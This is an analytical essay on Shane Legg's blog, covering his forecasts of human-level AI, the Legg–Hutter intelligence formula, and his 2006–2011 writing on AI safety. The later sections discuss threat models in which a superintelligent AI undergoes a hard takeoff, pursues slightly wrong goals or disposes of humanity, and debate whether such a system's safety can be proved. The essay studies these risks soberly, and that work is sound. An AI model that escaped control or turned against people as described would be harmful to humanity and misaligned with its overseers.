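# The Vetta Project: Shane Legg's blog and its forecasts of human-level AI

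## Shane Legg and the blog up to 2008

The Vetta Project was the personal blog of Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which is now part of Google and one of the leading AI laboratories. The blog ran at vetta.org during the 2000s and became inactive around the end of 2011. Legg wrote there about machine learning, neuroscience and the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. Near the end of the year he would review his predictions. The prediction people still quote is that AGI would arrive in about 2025. He later attached probabilities to this date.

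Many people were guessing when human-level AI would arrive, but Legg published numerical estimates, kept them unchanged for several years, and meanwhile started a company to build it. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the 2011 version to him in 2023 and asked how he had come so close to what the trends by then suggested.

Several of the posts now survive mainly in other people's copies and quotations. Al Fin (2009) quoted one at length in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, crediting "VettaProject", but doubted that AI would arrive so soon. When the link to a graph of Legg's forecast broke, a reader who had kept a copy put it back online.

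### How Legg came to the forecast

Legg completed a master's degree at the University of Auckland in 1996 with a thesis on Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical method of prediction that weighs every possible explanation of the data and favours the simple ones. He then worked as a software developer, for a time at Webmind, AI researcher Ben Goertzel's start-up. In those years he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that computing power would keep growing exponentially and make machines more intelligent than humans.

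Legg told Patel that he took two claims from the book: computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. If both claims held, an algorithm that could use more computation and data would become more valuable every year, and people would have good reason to look for one. Better algorithms would in turn make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. He reckoned that these trends should make it possible during the 2020s to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to start happening around then.

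The accounts differ on when he reached this view. In his December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that 2025 had been his prediction for the last ten years, and a year later he dated it to 1999. He told Patel "around 2001". According to a 2023 TIME profile, he made the prediction more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had just read Kurzweil. The two-year gap hardly matters to a forecast about 2025, but all these accounts rely on Legg's own recollection, given about ten years afterwards at the earliest. Hindsight may also have improved the reasoning he gave Patel, since the 2009 post argues from supercomputer speeds and neuroscientists' findings about the brain and does not mention the growth of data.

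He took the prediction seriously enough to go back to university. In 2003, according to TIME, he began a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who had worked out a mathematical theory of a perfectly intelligent agent. The University of Lugano accepted Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, on 17 June 2008. The thesis won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit working on the dangers of advanced AI. He later criticised the institute's approach to safety on the blog.

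After postdoctoral work in finance at Lugano, Legg moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. His supervisor there was Peter Dayan, known for work on how the brain learns from reward. In 2009 Legg met Demis Hassabis, a fellow researcher at the unit, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. A notice on the events site Upcoming for a talk from Legg's time at the Gatsby Unit gives a fair idea of his interests. The topics listed are, in order, what intelligence is, Hutter's theory, what the brain might teach a designer of AI, and whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea.

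### The term AGI

Legg also suggested the term "Artificial General Intelligence", according to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it would cause too much trouble, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, his former employee, replied with the term. Goertzel did not love it, but he preferred it to the other suggestions and began using it widely.

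Some years later, someone pointed out to Goertzel that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" first, in a 1997 paper on arms races called *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper names it, along with molecular manufacturing, as a technology that could upset the balance between military powers. Legg arrived at the phrase independently, and Goertzel did most to spread it.

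Goertzel avoided "strong AI", the term Kurzweil used, for two reasons. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of systems such as a champion chess computer, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a different thesis, about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. He conceded that the new term was imperfect too, because no real system is totally general, so "general" has to be a matter of degree. Legg was working in Lugano on how to measure that degree.

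### A formula for intelligence

According to its catalogue entry, *Machine super intelligence* (2008) is a theoretical work on how an agent should best behave in an unfamiliar environment. Legg and Hutter had published the work's central formula a few months earlier in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts, summarised them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

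In their framework, an agent is anything that picks actions. An environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action, and the reward is a number showing how well things are going. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a clever player eventually notices and changes the guess. Almost any task can be described this way. The agent never needs to understand an instruction because it learns from the reward what counts as success, as animals do when experimenters train them.

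The score of an agent π (pi) is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ (mu) that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total cannot exceed 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

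Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so some weighting is unavoidable. Legg and Hutter chose this one to build in Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They give the example of an IQ test question that asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 counts as wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

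A toy case shows how the weights work. The shortest description of environment A is 3 bits long, and that of environment B is 6 bits long. The comparison is between a specialist that excels at B and a generalist that does well at A and poorly at B.

| | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Environment B (6 bits) | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
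| Weighted score | | 0.028 | 0.103 |

The specialist has the higher unweighted total, 1.1 to 1.0, but the generalist's weighted score is more than three times the specialist's. A real game such as chess takes far more than 6 bits to describe, so skill at chess alone adds almost nothing to the score. That is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations.

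They then describe a series of increasingly capable learners. One that remembers two steps back can master an environment that rewards the agent only for alternating its actions, which the crude learner cannot. One that also looks two steps ahead can master a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn and climbing earns nothing until the ride down, which earns a much larger one. Each learner can do whatever the previous one can, and scores higher. The series ends with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which by construction no other agent can outscore. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

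Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To be sure of K, one would have to know that no shorter program produces the same description. Some shorter candidates keep running, and no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually finish. One can therefore find a short description but cannot, in general, prove that it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of the measure. They reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, which nobody can check in full, so they rely on a set of partial tests. Legg was still working on a practical version after founding DeepMind. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) concede that building a usable test from the definition "is not straightforward".

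*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but raises a deeper objection to the choice of weights by rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor behind it. In the toy case, the generalist's lead comes entirely from that appeal, so anyone who does not accept it has no reason to accept the ranking.

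Even those who accept it must decide which computer's programs to count, since a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter reply that switching from one reasonable machine to another adds at most a small, fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. But the bits are in an exponent, so even a few can change the scores a lot. If a second machine described A in 6 bits and B in 3, the specialist would win by 0.127 to 0.038. This is awkward because Legg and Hutter rejected the usual way of discounting future rewards on the grounds that it would leave a free parameter in the definition. Legg later conceded the point to Patel, calling the choice of machine a free parameter and "an unresolved part of the whole problem".

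A more practical problem for forecasting human-level AI is that the formula doesn't define a human level. IQ compares a person with other people, but Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that would work equally well for a fly or a chatbot. They give no score for a human and say it is hard to know what one would be. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so a person might not do especially well across all computable environments, and they raise the possibility that some machine learning algorithms would compare quite well. A machine could in principle overtake people on this scale and still be unable to do an office job. When Legg wrote on the blog of "roughly human level AGI", he was therefore relying on the ordinary sense of the words, since his thesis set no threshold for it.

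### From a year to a distribution

Up to 2008, Legg's forecast seems to have been a single year. In a post at the end of 2010, he wrote that the date had not changed since 1999 and that he first gave it as a probability distribution in 2009. He chose a log-normal distribution and quoted more than one summary figure from it in his posts.

A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve. It suits waiting times, which cannot be negative but can be very long. On an ordinary bell curve, an event is as likely to come five years early as five years late, whereas a log-normal curve is symmetric in ratios, so the event is as likely to take less than half the middle estimate as more than double it.

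Suppose a forecaster in 2000 gives an event even odds of happening within 10 years, and about a two in three chance of taking between 5 and 20. The median, the year with even odds before and after it, is 2010. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2006, because the probability curve rises steeply and peaks early. The mean, the average of all possible years weighted by probability, is about 2013, because a few very late outcomes make it later. A 90% credibility region, the range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the event, runs from about 2003 to 2031. All four describe the same belief, but a reader who hears only "2006" will think the forecaster much more hopeful than one who hears only "2013".

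## The forecasts of 2009, 2010 and 2011

On 31 October 2009, before he put his argument on the blog, Legg presented it to UKH+, a British group interested in how technology might change human beings. According to a blogger's account, *Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009), the talk assumed that computers would keep getting faster, that researchers would have powerful algorithms that explain and reproduce deep belief networks, and that they would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. A deep belief network is a many-layered neural network that learns, one layer at a time, to model the data it receives. The blogger thought the first assumption uncontentious. Legg spent about 30 slides and 100 minutes, including questions, on the second. One of his examples was MC-AIXI, a program that approximates Hutter's ideal agent and could already learn to play tic-tac-toe.

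### The argument of December 2009

The same premises appear in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, which was online by 8 December. Legg began with hardware, plotting the speeds of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and extending the line. The next two points were machines that engineers had already partly built. The third was more speculative. IBM was discussing a machine for 2019 that would perform 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, 50 times as many as the one it was due to deliver in a little over a year. Legg predicted that the fastest machines would reach about 10^18 by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed somewhat. People had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that the trend could not last another decade.

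Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore", but his post never estimates how much computing the brain does. Tim Tyler, a blogger who had published a similar forecast in 2008, addressed this question in a talk on superintelligence. He explained that the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared cells in the retina with electronic equipment doing much the same job, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. Estimates of this kind put human-level hardware in supercomputers around 2010 and in desktop computers around 2020. If they were roughly right, the computing power Legg expected would be more than enough.

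These estimates could be far too low if the brain were a quantum computer. Legg asked a physicist at University College London, who told him that the recent papers suggesting this relied on assumptions almost everyone in the field thought false. A commenter suggested that computer hardware might be on the wrong path altogether, since the brain runs on about 30 watts. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency, so a core running at a tenth of the speed needs a hundredth of the energy. A hundred slow cores therefore use as much energy as one fast core and do ten times the work, if the problem can be split into enough parallel pieces. Graphics chips were already moving towards many slower cores, but were still many orders of magnitude away from the brain.

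That left the algorithms. Legg had spent the year among neuroscientists, and what they knew of the brain looked to him like a sensible design for an AGI. It had a hierarchy for perceiving and acting over different lengths of time, more precise control of movement, and underneath them a system for reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. This system seemed to use temporal difference learning, a method already familiar in AI, in which the learner predicts how much reward is coming and then corrects that prediction using later ones. Leading researchers told Legg that they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked in the brain.

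Legg was looking for hints, and didn't think an engineer had to copy all this. Many people had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and the brain's use of it was good evidence that they were wrong. He wrote in the comments that each such finding narrows the range of designs in which a working one is known to exist.

The hard part was the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception, language and planning. Legg could not tell how much real progress neuroscientists were making on it, and he expected them to be of little use to AGI designers for at least five years. He was betting that machine learning would get there first, and guessed that within the next ten years deep belief networks and several related methods would produce something powerful enough to "fill the role of cortex within an AGI".

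The forecast depends heavily on that guess, which is the least supported part of the argument. Legg had 50 years of data for supercomputers and the opinion of the people studying reinforcement learning. For the cortex, he offered no trend or rate of progress, only a list of promising methods and a plan to spend most of 2010 looking into them.

He still thought the most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" was about 2025, but his mean estimate was 2028. He said he had not become more pessimistic, but writing his beliefs down more systematically had shown him how much probability he gave to the years between 2030 and 2040, which raised the mean. His 90% credibility region was 2018 to 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did.

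By mid-January 2010 he had added *The Teenies*, a set of forecasts for the coming decade. He predicted that more groups would start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and that they would become more mainstream and better funded. Some would build small AGIs that learned to do interesting things but were "nowhere near human level intelligence". Neuroscientists would have a rough sketch of how the whole brain works but probably still wouldn't understand the cortex very well. Legg therefore expected AI to be far from human level at the end of the 2010s, yet he thought 2025 was the most likely year for it to reach that level. In the comments he ruled out getting there by simulating a scanned brain. He thought computers might be powerful enough in 15 to 25 years, but a wiring diagram would not show the strength of the connections between neurons. He also mentioned that he and a few colleagues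 were looking for funding, and that venture capitalists did not seem the right people to ask first. They founded DeepMind later that year.

### The forecasts of 2010 and 2011

Legg did not change the forecast in his next annual review, *Goodbye 2010*. He called it his longest running prediction and now described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025.

In 2011 Legg answered the same question in a different form. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the future of AI, was emailing experts to ask about the risks of AI. He asked Legg by what year he would give a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. The interviewer also asked for a milestone that would indicate human-level AI was within five years. Legg found this difficult,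 but thought "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds, and apply what it had understood from one game to another.

On 31 December 2011, in *Goodbye 2011, hello 2012*, Legg again kept his mean of 2028 and mode of 2025, provided nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. He also expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", or by the end of 2019, in a passage quoted in *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, an essay on progress in machine learning. He meant a single system with basic vision, sound processing, control of movement and language. It would have to learn essentially all of these abilities, whereas older systems relied on rules written by programmers, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

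### What the numbers imply

In these posts Legg gave a mode and a mean but no median. If his beliefs followed a log-normal curve exactly, those two figures determine the median. The calculation that follows is not Legg's.

Two numbers fix such a curve. One is μ, the logarithm of the median waiting time (it has nothing to do with the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula). The other is σ, which measures how spread out the curve is. In terms of these,

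mode = e^(μ − σ²)

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the second by the first removes μ and leaves mean/mode = e^(3σ²/2). Counting from the start of 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean 18. Then

σ² = (2/3) × ln(18/15) ≈ 0.122, so σ ≈ 0.349

μ = ln(18) − σ²/2 ≈ 2.830

and the median wait is e^2.830, or about 16.9 years. That is late 2026. The starting point makes little difference: counting from 2012, when the mode was 13 years away and the mean 16, also gives late 2026.

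The calculation did not use Legg's 90% region, so the region can be used to check the result. The curve puts about 89% of the probability between the start of 2018 and the end of 2036, so his three figures fit together well. Less than 2% of the probability falls before the region and about 9% after it. A range that left out 5% at each end would run from mid-2019 to early 2040. The shortest range that holds 90% of the probability runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, which is very close to the one Legg published, so he seems to have chosen the most probable years rather than leaving out equal amounts at each end.

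The curve also puts about 27% of the probability in the 2030s, which supports his remark about that decade. His own graph may have had a slightly longer tail, since a LessWrong commenter read it as showing a 95% chance of human-level AI by 2045, compared with about 98% on the calculated curve.

Legg's interview with LessWrong is harder to reconcile with the calculated curve. On the curve, the chance of AGI reaches 10% in about 2021 and 90% in mid-2036, but in the interview Legg gave 2018 and 2050 for those probabilities. His answers imply a 10% chance that AGI comes after 2050, compared with less than 1% on the curve.

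The interview's figures also fit a log-normal curve reasonably well, since they lie 7, 17 and 39 years after 2011, each wait a little over twice the one before. The curve's σ is about 0.67, nearly double the blog's, which makes the most likely year earlier, at about 2022, and the mean later, at about 2032. The interview forecast is much less certain than the blog's, even though both seem to centre on 2028.

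The blog and the interview give different forecasts. On the blog, 2028 is the mean, and the cumulative probability has already reached 57% by the start of that year. In the interview, 2028 is the median. Later retellings tend to merge the two. For instance, after Legg spoke to Patel in 2023, a news story reported that he had given even odds of AGI by 2028 on his blog at the end of 2011, but he gave those odds in the interview. The error shifts the median of the blog's forecast by only about a year, but it hides the larger disagreement between the two forecasts about how late AGI might be.

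It is unclear why Legg gave two such different spreads. Catastrophes can't explain the difference, because he set them aside in both forecasts. Perhaps he reused dates from the 2009 post, where 2018 was the bottom of the region and 2028 was the mean. He ended the year by repeating the blog's mode and mean.

### How optimistic the forecast was

Other people interested in AGI were making similar forecasts. Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* describes a survey that Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel ran at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on AGI. One question was when a machine would pass the Turing test by holding a conversation as a person would. *AGI-09 Survey*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, reports that 21 attendees took part and that their median date for a 50% chance was 2040. AI Impacts warns that people at such a conference are probably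 much more optimistic than other experts, and that respondents may have had different versions of the test in mind. Baum and the Goertzels suggested that Nobel-level science might take much longer than social conversation, so the 2040 date may be for something easier than AGI.

Less committed groups gave later dates. A 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had a median of 2050. The US National Science Foundation backed a volume on converging technologies whose 26 contributors gave a median of 2085 for AI equivalent to the human brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* summarises later surveys of AI researchers, which had a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

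| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's blog (calculated) | 2021 | late 2026 | mid-2036 |
| Legg's LessWrong interview | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| AGI-09 survey (Turing test) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Later surveys of AI researchers | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The four forecasts hardly differ in the first column. Legg's 90% dates were unusually early, particularly the one on the blog, which falls almost 40 years before the surveys'. Some others also expected rapid progress. Tyler's 2008 curve also peaked around 2025, even though it was for superintelligence, a step beyond human level. At the AGI-11 conference, nearly half of 60 participants expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts (2018).

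When a LessWrong reader quoted Legg's December 2010 forecast, another said it felt very optimistic and asked how typical it was of the field. A commenter replied that even surveys of people strongly selected for believing in AI usually showed a lower probability of human-level AI in the next few decades than Legg gave. The commenter guessed that a representative expert would put the chance of timelines like Legg's above 5% but below 50%.

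A participant in another thread argued against Legg that mainstream scientists ought to be behaving very differently if AGI might really be 15 years away. But Legg had written under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that most of the AGI researchers he knew left AGI out of their papers for fear that colleagues would call them cranks. If he was right, their silence is weak evidence of what they believed.

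In the same comments, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when equally clever people with similar knowledge would not agree on it. Shulman argued that Legg needed a good explanation of why the others were wrong. Legg answered that very few people followed all three of the relevant fields, which were theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that they were probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, adding that in his view cognitive science was unlikely to help much with building AGI.

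This does not really answer the objection. Legg could have been right about cognitive science and still too confident in his own window, since disagreement among informed people is a reason to widen a forecast. The spread he gave LessWrong in 2011 would have been much easier to defend against Shulman.

The blogger Al Fin rejected the whole approach, arguing that human intelligence is not algorithmic. Al Fin described the cortex as complex and often chaotic, and thought that a computer scientist who sees it as a machine running learning algorithms has misunderstood it. If that is right, engineers have no working model to copy, and building without one generally takes longer. But chaos is weak evidence that intelligence is not algorithmic, since computers simulate the weather, which is also chaotic. Legg also expected machine learning to replace the cortex and was not planning to copy it, and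 Al Fin allowed that machine intelligence might be reached by a different, algorithmic path. The criticism applies more strongly to Legg's reading of the brain's reward system, because there he did treat the brain as a guide to design.

A 2012 study of past AI predictions by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gave a more general reason for doubt. More than a third of the forecasters had predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. This pattern is suspicious because it appears regardless of the decade in which the forecasts were made. A date 20 years away is close enough to be exciting but far enough away that nobody will soon hold the forecaster to it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found an error behind another of the study's conclusions, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. After she cleaned up the data and combined them with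 surveys, the forecasts clustered around 2040 to 2050, according to a review of the evidence by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

In December 2009 Legg's mode was 15 years away and his mean 18, where Armstrong and Sotala would expect them. In his defence, he did not move the date. It was about 25 years away when he says he first chose it, in 1999, and only 13 by the end of 2011. If he had kept it the same distance away, he would by then have been predicting 2037. However, the early part of this record depends on his memory, and the published distribution covers only three Decembers. The curve also gave AGI practically no chance of arriving before 2012, so its absence over those years gave him no reason to change the forecast. The cortex was a better test, because he had promised a clearer picture of that problem after a year's work on it, and a year later he left the forecast where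 it was.

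## What Legg wrote about superintelligence and its dangers

Legg thought that AGI could lead to machine superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at most cognitive tasks, and that this might end in human extinction. The Singularity Institute shared this fear and proposed Friendly AI, AI designed, ideally with a mathematical proof, to stay safe for humanity however capable it becomes. Legg already doubted this approach in 2006.

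### Can anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a 2006 post in which Legg suspected that nobody could prove "the friendliness of arbitrarily powerful AIs". His intuition was that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. He had tried to prove this as a theorem, but his proof sketch failed, and he concluded that the question "remains open". He also said that nobody had a completely formal definition of "friendly", and he could not see Friendly AI getting very far without one.

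The suspicion fits a result that Legg published that year in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). For any program that predicts sequences, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The first program never learns the resulting sequence, although the second program is only slightly longer. A program that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

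Beyond a certain level, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular program reaches that level, even though such predictors exist. If they could prove this at every level, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some predictor reaches a given high level, and print that predictor. The short program would then be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the fact that predictors at that level have no short description.

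A later reader of the failed sketch took its main argument to be that if nobody can prove a machine is very powerful, nobody can prove it is both very powerful and safe, but noticed that a proof could assume the power and show only that if the machine is powerful, it is safe. Legg's broader intuition is also too strong as he worded it. An engineer can add a final step to any program to cut every message off at 100 characters, and can then prove that no message is longer, however complex the rest of the program is. This property is non-trivial, though far from friendliness.

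Other impossibility results have the same limit. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no checker can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. They imagine a program that runs a computation and harms people only if the computation finishes. A perfect checker for harm would also reveal whether any given computation finishes, which no general method can do. This does not rule out a proof about one program whose designers built it to be checkable.

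Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but thinks it will not help in practice. About 100 of the 10,000 or more people at a leading machine learning conference might attend its safety workshop. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would have at most a 9% chance of building the first AGI, so the world would probably have to deal with an arbitrary one. But workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build AGI, and a system designed with little thought for safety is still not an arbitrary program.

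The practical objections are more persuasive. Engineers would have to repeat a proof for every new version of the system, and they have no complete model of the physical world in which it acts. The proof might also contain a mistake, as *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* points out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute researcher most closely associated with Friendly AI, did not promise certainty. He told a commenter in 2008 that he wanted a precise statement of friendliness and a proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI has this property at the start, assuming its chips work correctly. Legg's argument from complexity does not show that this is impossible. His complaint about the missing definition of friendliness was harder to answer, because a proof requires a precise statement of the property being proved.

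### The 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky

By 2008 Legg was arguing less about whether a proof was possible and more about whether it would come in time. That autumn, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he had realised the AI he proposed in 1997 would have been deadly, so far as the plan made sense at all. He concluded that he should not go ahead until he knew it was safe. He argued that being more careful than one's rivals was not enough, because the problem might demand more care than anyone was taking.

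In the comments, Legg interpreted this as a plan to first find an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI and only then build a powerful AGI. He thought the plan was risky because someone working on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected finding the solution to take longer than it would take someone else to build the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on finding it first was unlikely to be the one that built it.

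Yudkowsky rejected the division into two steps. To him, Friendly AI was AGI research with the unstable designs ruled out, and doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". Legg answered that his point still held. The institute, he argued, was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it came second, its work would probably not affect the future of humanity.

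Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Legg thought it might not be hard to improve on the likely outcome, because most AI researchers he talked to thought it was nuts to worry about AGI safety. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one "that will only probably kill us" to one whose builders had never considered safety. He summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

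Nesov thought that partial safety was worth almost nothing. He compared it to having part of a 150-bit key. Someone who has the first 100 bits and finds 10 more at the last minute still cannot open the lock. He thought human morality is so complex that an AI with slightly wrong goals will destroy everything, much like one with completely wrong goals.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose an ordinary AGI project has a 1% chance of ending well. A very careful project with a 90% chance of ending well, but only a 1% chance of finishing first, adds about 0.9 percentage points to humanity's chances. Now suppose an ordinary project with a 20% chance of finishing first does some safety work. If the work raises that project's chance of ending well from 1% to 10%, it adds 1.8 points to humanity's chances. If it raises the project's chance only to 2%, it adds 0.2 points. Legg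 was assuming something like the first improvement, and Nesov something like the second, or less. Neither had evidence for his assumption, because nobody had an AGI to test partial safety measures on.

Legg and Nesov moved closer to agreement. Legg asked for a concrete case in which one would not want to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. Nesov replied that if this meant holding back an AGI and developing a Friendly one from its design, he saw nothing wrong with it. He also thought it would be better to convince whoever was likely to build AGI first of the danger, so that they let a safety team in, than to hope an AGI turned out friendly by luck.

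### Funding several teams

Legg proposed a way of doing this in an August 2009 blog post, "Funding safe AGI". He had the impression that the Singularity Institute considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could produce anything safe. He called this approach "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and expected it to fail.

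Legg wanted a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital company for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and replace them with teams that had new ideas. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

The plan addresses both of his objections from the year before. The safety researchers would eventually have a concrete design to work on, and an organisation with several teams is more likely than a single constrained project to have supported the team that succeeds. But the plan works only if somebody notices serious progress when it happens and there is enough time afterwards to do the safety work.

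The Singularity Institute doubted that there would be enough time. Goertzel, who rejected its view, could not find a clear statement of the argument for it, so he reconstructed one in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. In his version, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably go through a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to superhuman intelligence. If that is right, the stage at which Legg wanted to concentrate on safety might last only days. Yudkowsky raised a further objection in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He doubted that outsiders could hand their safety results to an AGI project late in its work, because its builders needed to care about safety from the start.

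Legg's own argument about the race also counts against his plan. If the leading team slows down to make its design safe, a rival outside the organisation can overtake it, as he had said would happen to the Singularity Institute. And a parent organisation that drops teams for lack of progress gives them all a reason to put speed before safety, at least until the last stage. The plan still seems better than one small project if several groups are likely to reach AGI at about the same time, because it puts safety researchers near the leading systems. It works best when the leading team is far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken.

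### The Halloween scenario

Two months later, in his Halloween talk to UKH+, Legg described what might happen if nobody solved the problem in time. He spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, and the last of his 43 slides presented what he called the "Halloween Scenario". Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, dates the talk's three assumptions, about computers, deep belief networks and the brain's reward system, to the early 2020s. The assumption about computers was that desktop machines performing 10^15 operations a second would be widely available by then.

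Legg concluded that many groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain. He also concluded that some of them would get promising results and so gain access to the supercomputers of the time, which would perform 10^18 operations a second.

According to Wood, the danger is that a group might develop an algorithm that is almost at human level on a desktop machine and then run it on one a thousand times as fast. Superintelligence could then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results. The one problem Legg saw was that there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI". Wood reports Legg as saying that even the people working on Friendly AI did not expect significant progress by then.

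Wood considered two responses. He thought of moving researchers from other kinds of AGI into Friendly AI, but this looked very hard because they worked independently in many countries. He also thought of looking for reasons to believe AGI would take longer, but considered it reckless to rely on them. A commenter added that people could probably create Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, which might be too late. Legg had made much the same point to Yudkowsky.

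The scenario is more a warning than a forecast. It is set a few years before 2025, the year Legg thought most likely for human-level AI. It also assumes that an algorithm becomes much more intelligent when given a thousand times the computing power, which Legg was less sure of two years later.

### The 2011 interview

The LessWrong interviewer who asked for Legg's timeline also asked how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI". Legg said it depended on the definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually, with technology likely playing a part, but that could be a million years away. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question was about badly built AI, so his overall estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would also depend on how likely people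 are to build it badly.

Legg thought prolonged suffering quite unlikely, since a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. One reader disagreed that humans would go extinct, arguing that most intelligent agents would value history and so keep some humans.

Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He ranked an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He wanted much more money for reducing the risk from AI, but warned that money alone was unlikely to help much and might make things worse. He thought the bigger obstacle was cultural, because the study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea of human-level AGI within their lifetimes. But he thought wider concern could also be dangerous, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or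 governments might be starting "to secretly panic", which could lead to an arms race.

The interviewer also asked whether a human-level AI might improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours, days or five years. Legg thought it more likely that the machine's builders, who understood how it worked, would first scale it up well beyond human level. It would then probably improve itself. This might go very fast, or it might be impossible, because even the best possible algorithms could gain less and less intelligence as computing power was added.

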